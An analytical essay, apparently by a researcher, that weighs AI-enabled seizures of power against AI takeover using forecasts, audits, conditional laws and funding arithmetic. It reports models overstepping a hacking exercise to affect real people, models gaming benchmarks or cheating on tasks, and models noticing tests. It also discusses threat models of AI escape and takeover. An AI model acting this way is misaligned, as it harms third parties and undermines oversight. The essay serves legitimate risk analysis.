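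Success on these tests may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. If AI improved at real work as fast as it does on the tests, a 33-fold gap would mean a lag of about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer.

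AI also does worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs, finding none of them useful. Political strategy is closer to this kind of work than to coding, because nobody can automatically check whether a plan for winning over a legislature is good.

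METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range: 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

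Largely because of METR's estimate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported little change in the forecasts. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model then gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's figures implied by November. A government that had planned to act once these forecasters expected automated AI research within two years would have had almost no advance notice that it would need to act.

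This evidence bears more on when a seizure might become possible than on whether anyone would attempt one or succeed. Davidson's account of secret loyalties requires AI that does most AI research, so the acceleration at Anthropic brings that route closer. It is weaker evidence that robot soldiers are close, since AI is much better at coding than at controlling robots. A time horizon on software tasks is not evidence of whether a chief executive wants to rule, or whether generals would accept machines that obey only the president. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 because laws and rivals will restrain plotters can therefore keep that estimate, but one who chose it because the necessary AI was many decades away should raise it.

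### Agreeing beforehand what a sign would mean

Ordinary news does little to bring the rival estimates together, because each side can fit it into its own view. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* proposes that the two sides choose an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and agree in advance whether seeing it should raise or lower their estimates. For a pandemic, the event might be sustained transmission of a new virus between people. Both sides could accept that the event must come first and still disagree about how it should change their estimates, so they need to agree on both.

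Suppose an alarming model gives a 60% chance that a certain sign will appear within five years, and a reassuring model gives 10%. Someone who thinks the alarming model is 10% likely to be right should raise that probability to 40% if the sign appears and lower it to about 5% if it doesn't. The sign's absence is therefore informative too, unlike another year without a coup.

Claude Mythos shows what happens without such an agreement. Anthropic developed the model in 2026 and considered it too dangerous for general release. It could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, a program for repairing important software before similar models became common. The partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

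People worried about coups could reasonably conclude that Mythos had increased the risk. A small group with such a model could disrupt communications or other important systems at a decisive moment, which used to require many skilled people. If armies come to rely on autonomous weapons, hackers might disable or take over some of them. Others could conclude that the risk had fallen, because a company had recognized a danger, held back a valuable product and strengthened the defenders first. Project Glasswing supports both interpretations, because it protected important systems but also let one private company decide who could use a powerful capability and who could prepare for it. That is a mild form of what Davidson and colleagues call exclusive access.

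Suppose both sides had agreed beforehand to watch whether a competitor matched Mythos within six months. A quick match would reduce the danger of one company having exclusive access, but it would also make hacking tools more widely available. Because the same event can make one route to power less likely and another more likely, the two sides would need to agree on separate signs for each route.

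### Which signs would be useful?

Davidson suggested several things to watch, although he didn't think he had an especially good answer. One was the gap in ability between the leading AI companies, and between them and models that anyone can download. A large gap would suggest exclusive access to the most capable AI. If one company doubled its pace of progress while its rivals stayed at their old pace, it would gain a year's lead every year. Analysts can easily compare released models, but a company could keep its best system for internal use, and anyone plotting to seize power would have good reason to do so. So although a large gap between public models can be a warning sign, a small one doesn't show that the companies' best systems are close in ability.

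Military automation is probably the best of the candidates, because it bears directly on whether plotters still need other people. Davidson and his critics could both accept that the risk rises when a force can occupy a capital without soldiers who might refuse. The number of people who would have to cooperate in an operation on home soil is a better measure than the number of drones, because a thousand drones might still need a thousand pilots, any of whom could refuse. Armies usually take years to buy and deploy new systems, which would give some warning, but secrecy or a war could shorten that time.

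Oversight of how companies use their own AI is a different kind of sign, since it measures how well protected a country is rather than how close the danger is. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can investigate a company from the inside but may be unable to publish much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Even people who had seen the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Davidson doesn't think such information has to be public, as long as several independent institutions have it. If no institution outside a company can see how its executives use its strongest systems, a government doesn't need to wait for another sign before asking for access.

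Measures of democratic health, such as free elections, press freedom and government censorship, have the longest records. They are also useful to people who expect little from AI, since in Treisman's model even a modest fall in a country's democracy score makes a breakdown much more likely. But they would not detect a secret loyalty planted by a chief executive, and their warning of an executive coup could come too late, because a legislature the president already controls is unlikely to adopt safeguards against that president. Any threshold for acting would therefore have to be a small decline, measured by an organization the government doesn't control.

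### Laws that take effect when a sign appears

Besides agreeing on what a sign means, a legislature can pass a law now that takes effect when the sign appears. Suppose the audits cost 1 unit, including 0.2 for preparation such as securing legal access, training staff and testing methods. The government could pay for the preparation now and spend the remaining 0.8 only after the sign appears.

The table compares the net benefits at a risk of 1.4%, assuming that prepared audits are fully effective, audits started from nothing after the warning are half as effective, and there are no false alarms.

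| Chance that the sign appears in time | Full audits now | Prepare now, finish after the sign | Do nothing until the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Preparing now is better than full audits if the sign appears in time in more than about 73% of cases. If false alarms forced the government to complete the audits half the time anyway, that threshold would rise to 86%. Nobody knows whether any of Davidson's signs is that reliable, and a secret loyalty might produce no visible sign. A conditional law is much better suited to military automation than to plots inside companies.

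Conditional laws may still attract people who disagree about the risk. If the sign has an 80% chance of appearing in time, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.3% would reject full audits but would gain 0.28 units from preparing now, slightly more than the 0.24 units from waiting for the sign before doing anything. Someone who put the risk at 1.4% would also prefer preparation to full audits. Anyone who put the risk above about 2%, as Davidson does, would do better to start full audits immediately. A conditional law also partly addresses Hanson's worry about premature warnings, because its supporters don't have to tell the public that the danger is close.

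The hardest part is deciding who declares that the sign has appeared. If the law leaves this to the president, it will fail if the president is the plotter. A legislature could give the task to several independent bodies, but a plotter might hide the evidence from them. A stronger design would start the audits on a fixed date unless those bodies certified that the sign was absent. Hiding evidence would then make the audits more likely instead of postponing them. The country would sometimes pay for audits it didn't need, at 0.8 units each time. A president could still ask the legislature to repeal the law, but only in public, and trying to cancel the audits shortly before they were due would itself be a warning.

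## Is it arbitrary to rank power seizure above other AI risks?

A legislature can pass a conditional law on audits without deciding whether a seizure of power is a worse danger than an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic. But donors and researchers who can work on only one problem have to decide, and they disagree. At the Existential Security Summit, 16 people ranked nine areas by where they would send a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. They put AI-enabled concentration of human power first, AI that seeks power for itself second and biological risks fifth. The organizer cautioned that the sample was tiny and that the people who chose to answer were probably not typical. 80,000 Hours instead ranks AI takeover first.

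### What a ranking needs

The objection is that nobody can justify ranking one AI risk above another. A ranking needs an estimate for each risk, each estimate depends on a reference class, and choosing a different class can reverse the order. Neither evidence nor argument has settled which classes are right. Someone who ranks power seizure first may therefore have simply picked the classes that produce that ranking.

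The figures given earlier show how much the ranking can depend on which estimates are used. The range for a seizure of power in the United States is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, and Freitas-Groff's range for human extinction caused by AI is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Taking the low end for seizure and the high end for extinction makes extinction about 1,700 times as likely as seizure, while the opposite choice makes seizure 1,000 times as likely as extinction. The two events differ in scope and period, but correcting for those differences would not close so wide a gap.

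To decide on the audits, a government only had to judge whether the risk was above or below their break-even point. Ranking risks is harder because it means comparing estimates that are equally uncertain.

A good argument for taking a risk seriously seldom helps to rank it against other risks. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes a lecture by Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center. Christiano declined to give a probability of AI catastrophe, but said it was plausible enough to prepare for, whether the chance is 5%, 50% or 90%. People who worry about coups can make the same argument. Henry agrees with Christiano that we need to understand AI systems, but accepts that how much to spend on this should depend on the odds.

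### Are other AI risks easier to estimate?

One answer to the objection is that the probability of every serious AI risk is uncertain. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with roughly today's methods. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10% and, on another occasion, the existential threat at more than 50%.

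People with inside information are not much better placed to judge the risk. In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the danger from its own models, including the danger from *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that part in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report.

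Reassurance based on AI systems' limited capabilities stops being valid as those capabilities grow. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the models to game the benchmarks.

The probability of AI takeover is also uncertain, so it would be unfair to rank only power seizure lower for that reason. But this doesn't justify ranking power seizure first, because we can't tell which of two unknown probabilities is higher.

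The two risks also differ in that researchers can already test part of the misalignment risk, which favors work on it. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions probably lies between 11% and 35%, a threefold range instead of a thousandfold one. The institute could also replay the scenario with one detail changed, and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

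Researchers can test whether a model would help with a coup, and auditors can look for a secret loyalty, but neither test shows whether anyone intends to attempt a coup. Nor can researchers put a chief executive through repeated constitutional crises to estimate how often that person would try to seize power. Asking potential plotters would not help much either, since some of them may not have formed the intention yet.

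A risk that depends on human intentions is easier to estimate when many people could cause it than when only a few could. Suppose one person in 10 million would use AI to make a biological weapon. A system with 100 million users would have about ten such people, and that estimate would be fairly stable because the group is so large. A seizure of power depends on a handful of people. Say 20 people could attempt one. The chance that at least one tries is 18% if each has a 1% chance of trying, but 0.2% if each has a 0.01% chance, and nobody could learn from only 20 people which figure is right.

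The tests on models are easy to overinterpret, because the step from misbehavior in a hacking exercise to control of the world remains as speculative as anything in the debate about coups. Henry quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes research into the inner workings of models will demonstrate misalignment where it exists but thinks a failure to find it "tells us little". Newer Claude models attacked less in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

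A donor can reasonably expect research on misalignment to produce evidence sooner than research on power seizures. For power seizures, this is a reason to prefer safeguards that work regardless of anyone's intentions, such as requiring two people to approve any change to a military AI system.

### Uncertainty that both risks share

Ranking two risks requires only the ratio of their probabilities, which can be much less uncertain than either probability. AI-enabled power seizure and AI takeover both require very capable AI. Cotra traces them to a single unknown, whether self-improving AI will suddenly lead to systems able to topple states or overpower humanity.

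Suppose the chance that such AI arrives in the period is somewhere between 1% and 100%. If it does arrive, a seizure of power has a chance of between 5% and 20%, and so does an AI takeover. The overall probability of each is then anywhere from 0.05% to 20%, a 400-fold range. But the chance that the AI arrives is the same number in both calculations, so it cancels:

chance of seizure / chance of takeover = (arrival × *a*) / (arrival × *b*) = *a* / *b*,

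where *a* and *b* are the chances once the AI exists. The ratio runs from 1/4 to 4, which is only a 16-fold range.

For example, a sceptic might give the AI a 2% chance of arriving and an enthusiast 80%. If both put *a* at 10% and *b* at 15%, the sceptic gets 0.2% for a seizure and 0.3% for a takeover, while the enthusiast gets 8% and 12%. Their estimates differ fortyfold, but both rank takeover as more likely than seizure. Much of the news about AI would also leave that order unchanged. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Someone who finds that persuasive should raise both estimates together.

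The cancellation is incomplete if the two dangers need different levels of AI. Surveillance, autonomous weapons and loyal AI officials might keep a dictator in power well before any AI system could defeat humanity. If the stronger AI has between a 10% and a 100% chance of following the weaker AI in time to matter, the ratio runs from 1/4 to 40, which widens the range from 16-fold to 160-fold.

Disputes about political history don't cancel, because whether courts, generals and rival companies would stop a plotter greatly affects *a* but has little effect on *b*. The sceptic who thought AI would be decisive in only one democratic breakdown in a hundred disagreed with Davidson on this point. If such doubts lower the bottom of the range for *a* from 5% to 0.1%, the ratio runs from 1/200 to 4, an 800-fold range that is nearly as wide as the disagreement about seizure alone.

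The difficulty of alignment can even push the two risks in opposite directions. A plotter needs AI that obeys, whereas an AI takeover needs AI that doesn't. 80,000 Hours notes that people who want power may hesitate to use AI if they fear it will turn on them. Suppose that very capable AI exists. If developers can reliably make it do what its operators want, a seizure has a 20% chance and an AI takeover 1%. If they can't, a seizure has a 5% chance and a takeover 20%. With *s* as the chance that developers succeed, the two risks are equal when

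5 + 15*s* = 20 − 19*s*,

which gives an *s* of 44%. On these invented figures, someone who thinks success is more likely than that should rate a seizure as the likelier event, and someone who thinks it less likely should rate AI takeover higher.

Well-informed people fall on both sides of that line. Bensinger and colleagues clearly expect failure. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher evhub judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Neither view is based on how often coups have happened, so settling every dispute about political reference classes could still leave open which risk to put first.

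### Why some priorities have shifted

Ten years ago, people who wanted to protect the very long-term future mostly worried about extinction. Many now give more attention to power concentration, and some of their reasons correspond to quantities in these calculations. Alignment looks more promising than it did, since current models usually interpret even brief, vague requests correctly. When models are misaligned, they often fail in recognizable ways, such as cheating to finish a task. AI has also progressed quickly but without a sudden jump, which gives ambitious people time to notice how useful it would be to control very powerful AI but may not give governments time to stop them. Finally, the US federal government has shown less respect for the separation of powers than many people expected at this stage.

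The shift also has causes that are not evidence about risk. The conflict over OpenAI's board made the pursuit of power inside AI companies vivid. American politics became more divided, which makes protecting democracy feel more urgent. Power concentration is also easier to explain to outsiders than extinction, so people who want a broad coalition have an incentive, perhaps an unconscious one, to emphasize it. Any of these could change a person's priorities without changing how likely any of the risks are. The survey at the summit recorded only how people ranked the risks, so we can't tell from it whether their reasons were good.

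An older argument for putting extinction first is that it is permanent, whereas most attempts to shape the distant future lose their effect within years or centuries. Dictatorships, for example, have often ended because the dictator died. The argument is weaker if a government run by AI could keep serving a ruler's values after the ruler's death, as 80,000 Hours fears. It is stronger if rapid technological change keeps upsetting the balance of power, as it has in the past.

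### How far does neglectedness go?

A risk that is no larger than others can still deserve priority for additional researchers if hardly anyone is working on it. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, not all of them full time. As of September 2025, the only public round of grants it knew of totaled $4 million, although more private money was available. The organizer of the summit survey guesses that the AI safety and effective altruism communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labor, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentration of human power.

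Companies' documents suggest a similar imbalance. The misalignment chapter in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more than 60 pages long, but in the published version, less than a page of it covers the claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. That category seems to include secret loyalties.

To compare a gap in effort with a gap in probability, one has to assume how quickly the returns to effort diminish. A common assumption is that each doubling of effort removes the same share of the risk. The value of one more researcher is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the number already working on it:

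relative value = ratio of probabilities × ratio of harms × gap in effort.

The table applies a gap of 10 to 100 times to the earlier ranges. A value above 1 means the next researcher would do more good working on power seizure than on AI takeover.

| What people disagree about | Seizure relative to AI takeover: probability | Harm | Relative value of the next researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the risk once capable AI exists | 1/4 to 4 | equal | 2.5 to 400 |
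| the same | 1/4 to 4 | a tenth | 0.25 to 40 |
| political history as well | 1/200 to 4 | equal | 0.05 to 400 |
| everything, with any pair of reference classes | 1/1,700 to 1,000 | equal | 0.006 to 100,000 |

Neglectedness settles the comparison only in the top row, where power seizure is the better choice even with the least favorable ratio and the smallest gap in effort. In every other row, the answer depends on which value in the range one accepts, although most of each range lies above 1.

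The top row also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If they diminish more slowly, so that total benefit grows with the square root of effort, a tenfold gap makes the next researcher only about three times as valuable, and the bottom of the range drops from 2.5 to 0.8. The first people in a new field might even achieve less than those who follow, because they first have to work out what the problem is.

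How neglected AI-enabled power seizure looks depends on who is counted as working on it. Judges, election monitors, investigative journalists and constitutional lawyers all work against concentrated power, even if few of them think about AI. Suppose there are 50 specialists in AI-enabled seizures and between 500 and 5,000 people working on AI takeover. Suppose also that 10,000 of those other professionals are each a tenth as useful against an AI-enabled seizure as a specialist. Together they count as another 1,000 specialists, and the ratio of people working on takeover to people working on seizures falls from between 10 and 100 to between about 0.5 and 5. A fair count would also include some ordinary computer security work as helping to prevent AI takeover. But an election monitor is unlikely to find a secret loyalty in a military AI system, so neglectedness is a much better argument for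 technical audits than for defending democracy in general.

The advantage would also shrink as more people moved into the field. If the number of specialists grew tenfold, the guessed gap would fall to between 1 and 10, and the low end of the top row would drop to 0.25. Neglectedness can therefore justify moving the next few hundred people without justifying a permanent place at the top of the list.

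### Which kind of takeover would be worse?

The table's second row assumes that a human takeover would do a tenth as much harm as an AI takeover. In a *human takeover*, one person or a small group uses AI to take over the world, perhaps after seizing the leading state. Davidson has used the one-tenth figure for the sake of argument, to show that coups could still be worth working on because they are neglected. He himself thinks a human takeover might be even worse than an AI takeover.

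The first argument for that view concerns who would be in charge. 80,000 Hours thinks that people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits, and that even well-meaning rulers would have little reason to consider anyone else once their position was secure. The Khmer Rouge, whose leaders had unchecked power, killed a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. AI developers, by contrast, can try to train decent values into their systems. evhub compared what Claude 3 Opus and an ordinary person would each want after ideal reflection, and found it a close call but would probably prefer Claude's wishes.

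That comparison is flawed because a person who took over the world would not be an ordinary person, and an AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to give the system the values they wanted. Human rulers usually have a use for other humans and tend to care about at least a few of them. Bensinger and colleagues think that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would have the wrong goals, and that people would not survive it.

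People who take AI takeover seriously disagree about whether humanity would survive it. The survey's organizer thinks humanity would probably survive past 2100 after losing control to AI, with a chance of perhaps 80%. On this view, it would be enough for a few AI systems to care very slightly about human survival, because keeping the species alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources. Others expect a takeover to kill either almost nobody or almost everybody.

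If most people would survive either event, the comparison depends on who shapes the future afterwards and how well. In that case, a human takeover could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth as bad as an AI takeover to somewhat worse than one. This range is narrow compared with the disagreement about probability, but it is wide enough to change the answer in the top row of the table, the only row that had a clear answer.

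### Could preventing a seizure make an AI takeover more likely?

So far, the risks of human takeover and AI takeover have been treated as independent. One critic of Davidson's argument pointed out that if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and would also prevent one, then stopping the human takeover could do harm.

Suppose an AI takeover would do 1,000 units of harm and a human takeover 100. A human takeover ends the race between AI developers, which in the critic's version eliminates the risk of an AI takeover. If that risk would otherwise have been 20%, preventing the human takeover avoids 100 units of harm but leaves an expected 200 units from an AI takeover. The two amounts are equal when the risk is 10%.

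The critic believed that most people who have thought hard about AI risk put it above 10%. The evidence for that is mixed. Henry cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Some critics of the survey thought its framing encouraged alarming answers. The question was also not limited to AI takeover.

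A more basic difficulty is that seizing power in one state doesn't end the race between states. If a coup in the United States lowered the chance of an AI takeover only from 20% to 15%, preventing the coup would save 100 units and lose 50. The argument works only if a seizure reduces the danger by more than 10 percentage points. That might happen if the country were far enough ahead in AI for its new ruler to stop everyone else, but it would not happen in a close race.

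Finnveden and Davidson also reply that the two risks are correlated. If a coup succeeds and the AI systems hand power to the person who ordered it, they have obeyed when disobeying was most tempting. That suggests alignment was going well, so an AI takeover was never very likely in that world. If its chance was 5% instead of 20%, preventing the coup gains 100 units and loses at most 50. The critic was not convinced, because a disloyal AI might keep a human figurehead for as long as that was convenient. That may be so, but then the coup has not removed the danger of an AI takeover, and the argument for letting the coup happen rests mainly on the premise that it would.

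Attempted coups could themselves cause AI takeovers. A plotter has to trust AI systems with the operation and can't easily ask people to supervise them, because most people would oppose the plot. Suppose an AI takeover would cause a loss of 1,000 units, a human takeover would cause a loss of 100, and the chance of an AI takeover is 20% if nobody attempts a coup. The expected loss without an attempt is then 200 units. If an attempt would leave the AI in control 30% of the time and the plotter in control otherwise, the expected loss rises to 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 100 = 370 units. Under these assumptions, preventing an attempt reduces the expected loss as long as more than about 11% of attempts would end with the AI in control.

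Safeguards differ in their side effects, so it is more useful to ask about particular safeguards than about human takeover in general. The next table gives invented figures for how safeguards change the risks of AI takeover and human takeover. Each percentage point of AI takeover risk counts as 10 units. Each percentage point of human takeover risk counts as 1 unit if human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, and 10 if it is equally bad.

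| Safeguard | Human takeover | AI takeover | Value if human takeover is a tenth as bad | Value if equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden aims | −2 points | −0.5 points | 7 | 25 |
| Logs of executives' AI use | −2 points | no change | 2 | 20 |
| Splitting up a central AI project | −2 points | +0.5 points | −3 | 15 |

Audits score higher either way. If a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, 5 of their 7 units come from preventing AI takeover, so a funder who cares mostly about AI takeover should want them too. Davidson thinks most measures against human takeover also help prevent AI takeover. His examples include audits, transparency, monitoring and security against insiders.

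Splitting up a central project is harder to justify because it could revive racing between developers. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that concentrated control would also keep dangerous capabilities away from people who want to make biological weapons, and that if one country held all the power, the risk of a war between great powers would disappear. But the struggle to become the sole developer or the dominant country could make everyone more reckless. 80,000 Hours does not claim to know whether the overall effect on other AI risks is good or bad. Supporters of a split therefore need a view about how much worse AI takeover would be, which supporters of audits do not need.

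### Dividing effort instead of ranking

A funder with a large budget could avoid the ranking and divide the money between the risks. If each doubling of effort removes the same share of a risk, the best share of the budget for each risk is its share of the total expected harm (probability times severity). With two risks, power seizure and AI takeover, seizure should get 80% of the money if its expected harm is four times that of takeover, and 20% if it is a quarter.

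A funder who can't tell which of these is right loses little by splitting the money equally, because in either case an equal split achieves as much as a perfect division of a budget 18% smaller. Giving 80% to the wrong risk is as bad as losing more than half the budget. A funder who is 60% sure that seizure is the larger problem should give it 56%, which is 80% weighted by 0.6 plus 20% weighted by 0.4. Being 60% sure therefore justifies giving seizure only slightly more than half the money, even though it would be enough to put seizure first in a ranking.

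The current division is probably far from any of these. If the gap in effort is 10 to 100 times, power seizure gets between 1% and 9% of the combined total. Even the 20% share for the least favorable ratio is more than twice 9%, so the people who allocate this effort could conclude that power seizure deserves a larger share without deciding that it deserves the largest. This conclusion has the same weak points as the argument from neglectedness. If a human takeover is a tenth as bad, the right share is between about 2% and 29%, which overlaps with the current range. Including the dispute about political history lowers the bottom of the range to 0.5%.

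Dividing a budget also involves arbitrary choices, because someone has to decide what counts as one risk. If funders gave equal shares to power seizure, AI takeover and biological weapons, power seizure would get a third of the money. If they counted coups by companies and coups by governments separately, it would get half, although the danger hadn't changed. Weighting the shares by expected harm avoids this, because splitting a risk doesn't change its total expected harm, but it brings back the disputed estimates. Some projects also need a minimum size to work. Half an audit team might not be able to examine even one model properly, so spreading a small budget across five risks could fund five teams that are too small to be useful.

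The advice changes again for people who control only a small share of total spending. Suppose the field spends 100 units, 5 of them on preventing power seizure, and the right amount is 20. A donor with one unit should give all of it to preventing power seizure, since dividing it in the ideal proportions would leave almost the whole shortfall in place. The donor would choose this cause because others have underfunded it, and could do so while believing that AI takeover is four times as serious.

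People choosing a career also have to consider their own skills, which can easily matter more than a fourfold difference between the risks. A constitutional lawyer will probably achieve more by drafting rules for military AI than by studying how models learn. Better tests for hidden aims help against both risks, so a machine-learning researcher who builds them doesn't have to choose between the two.
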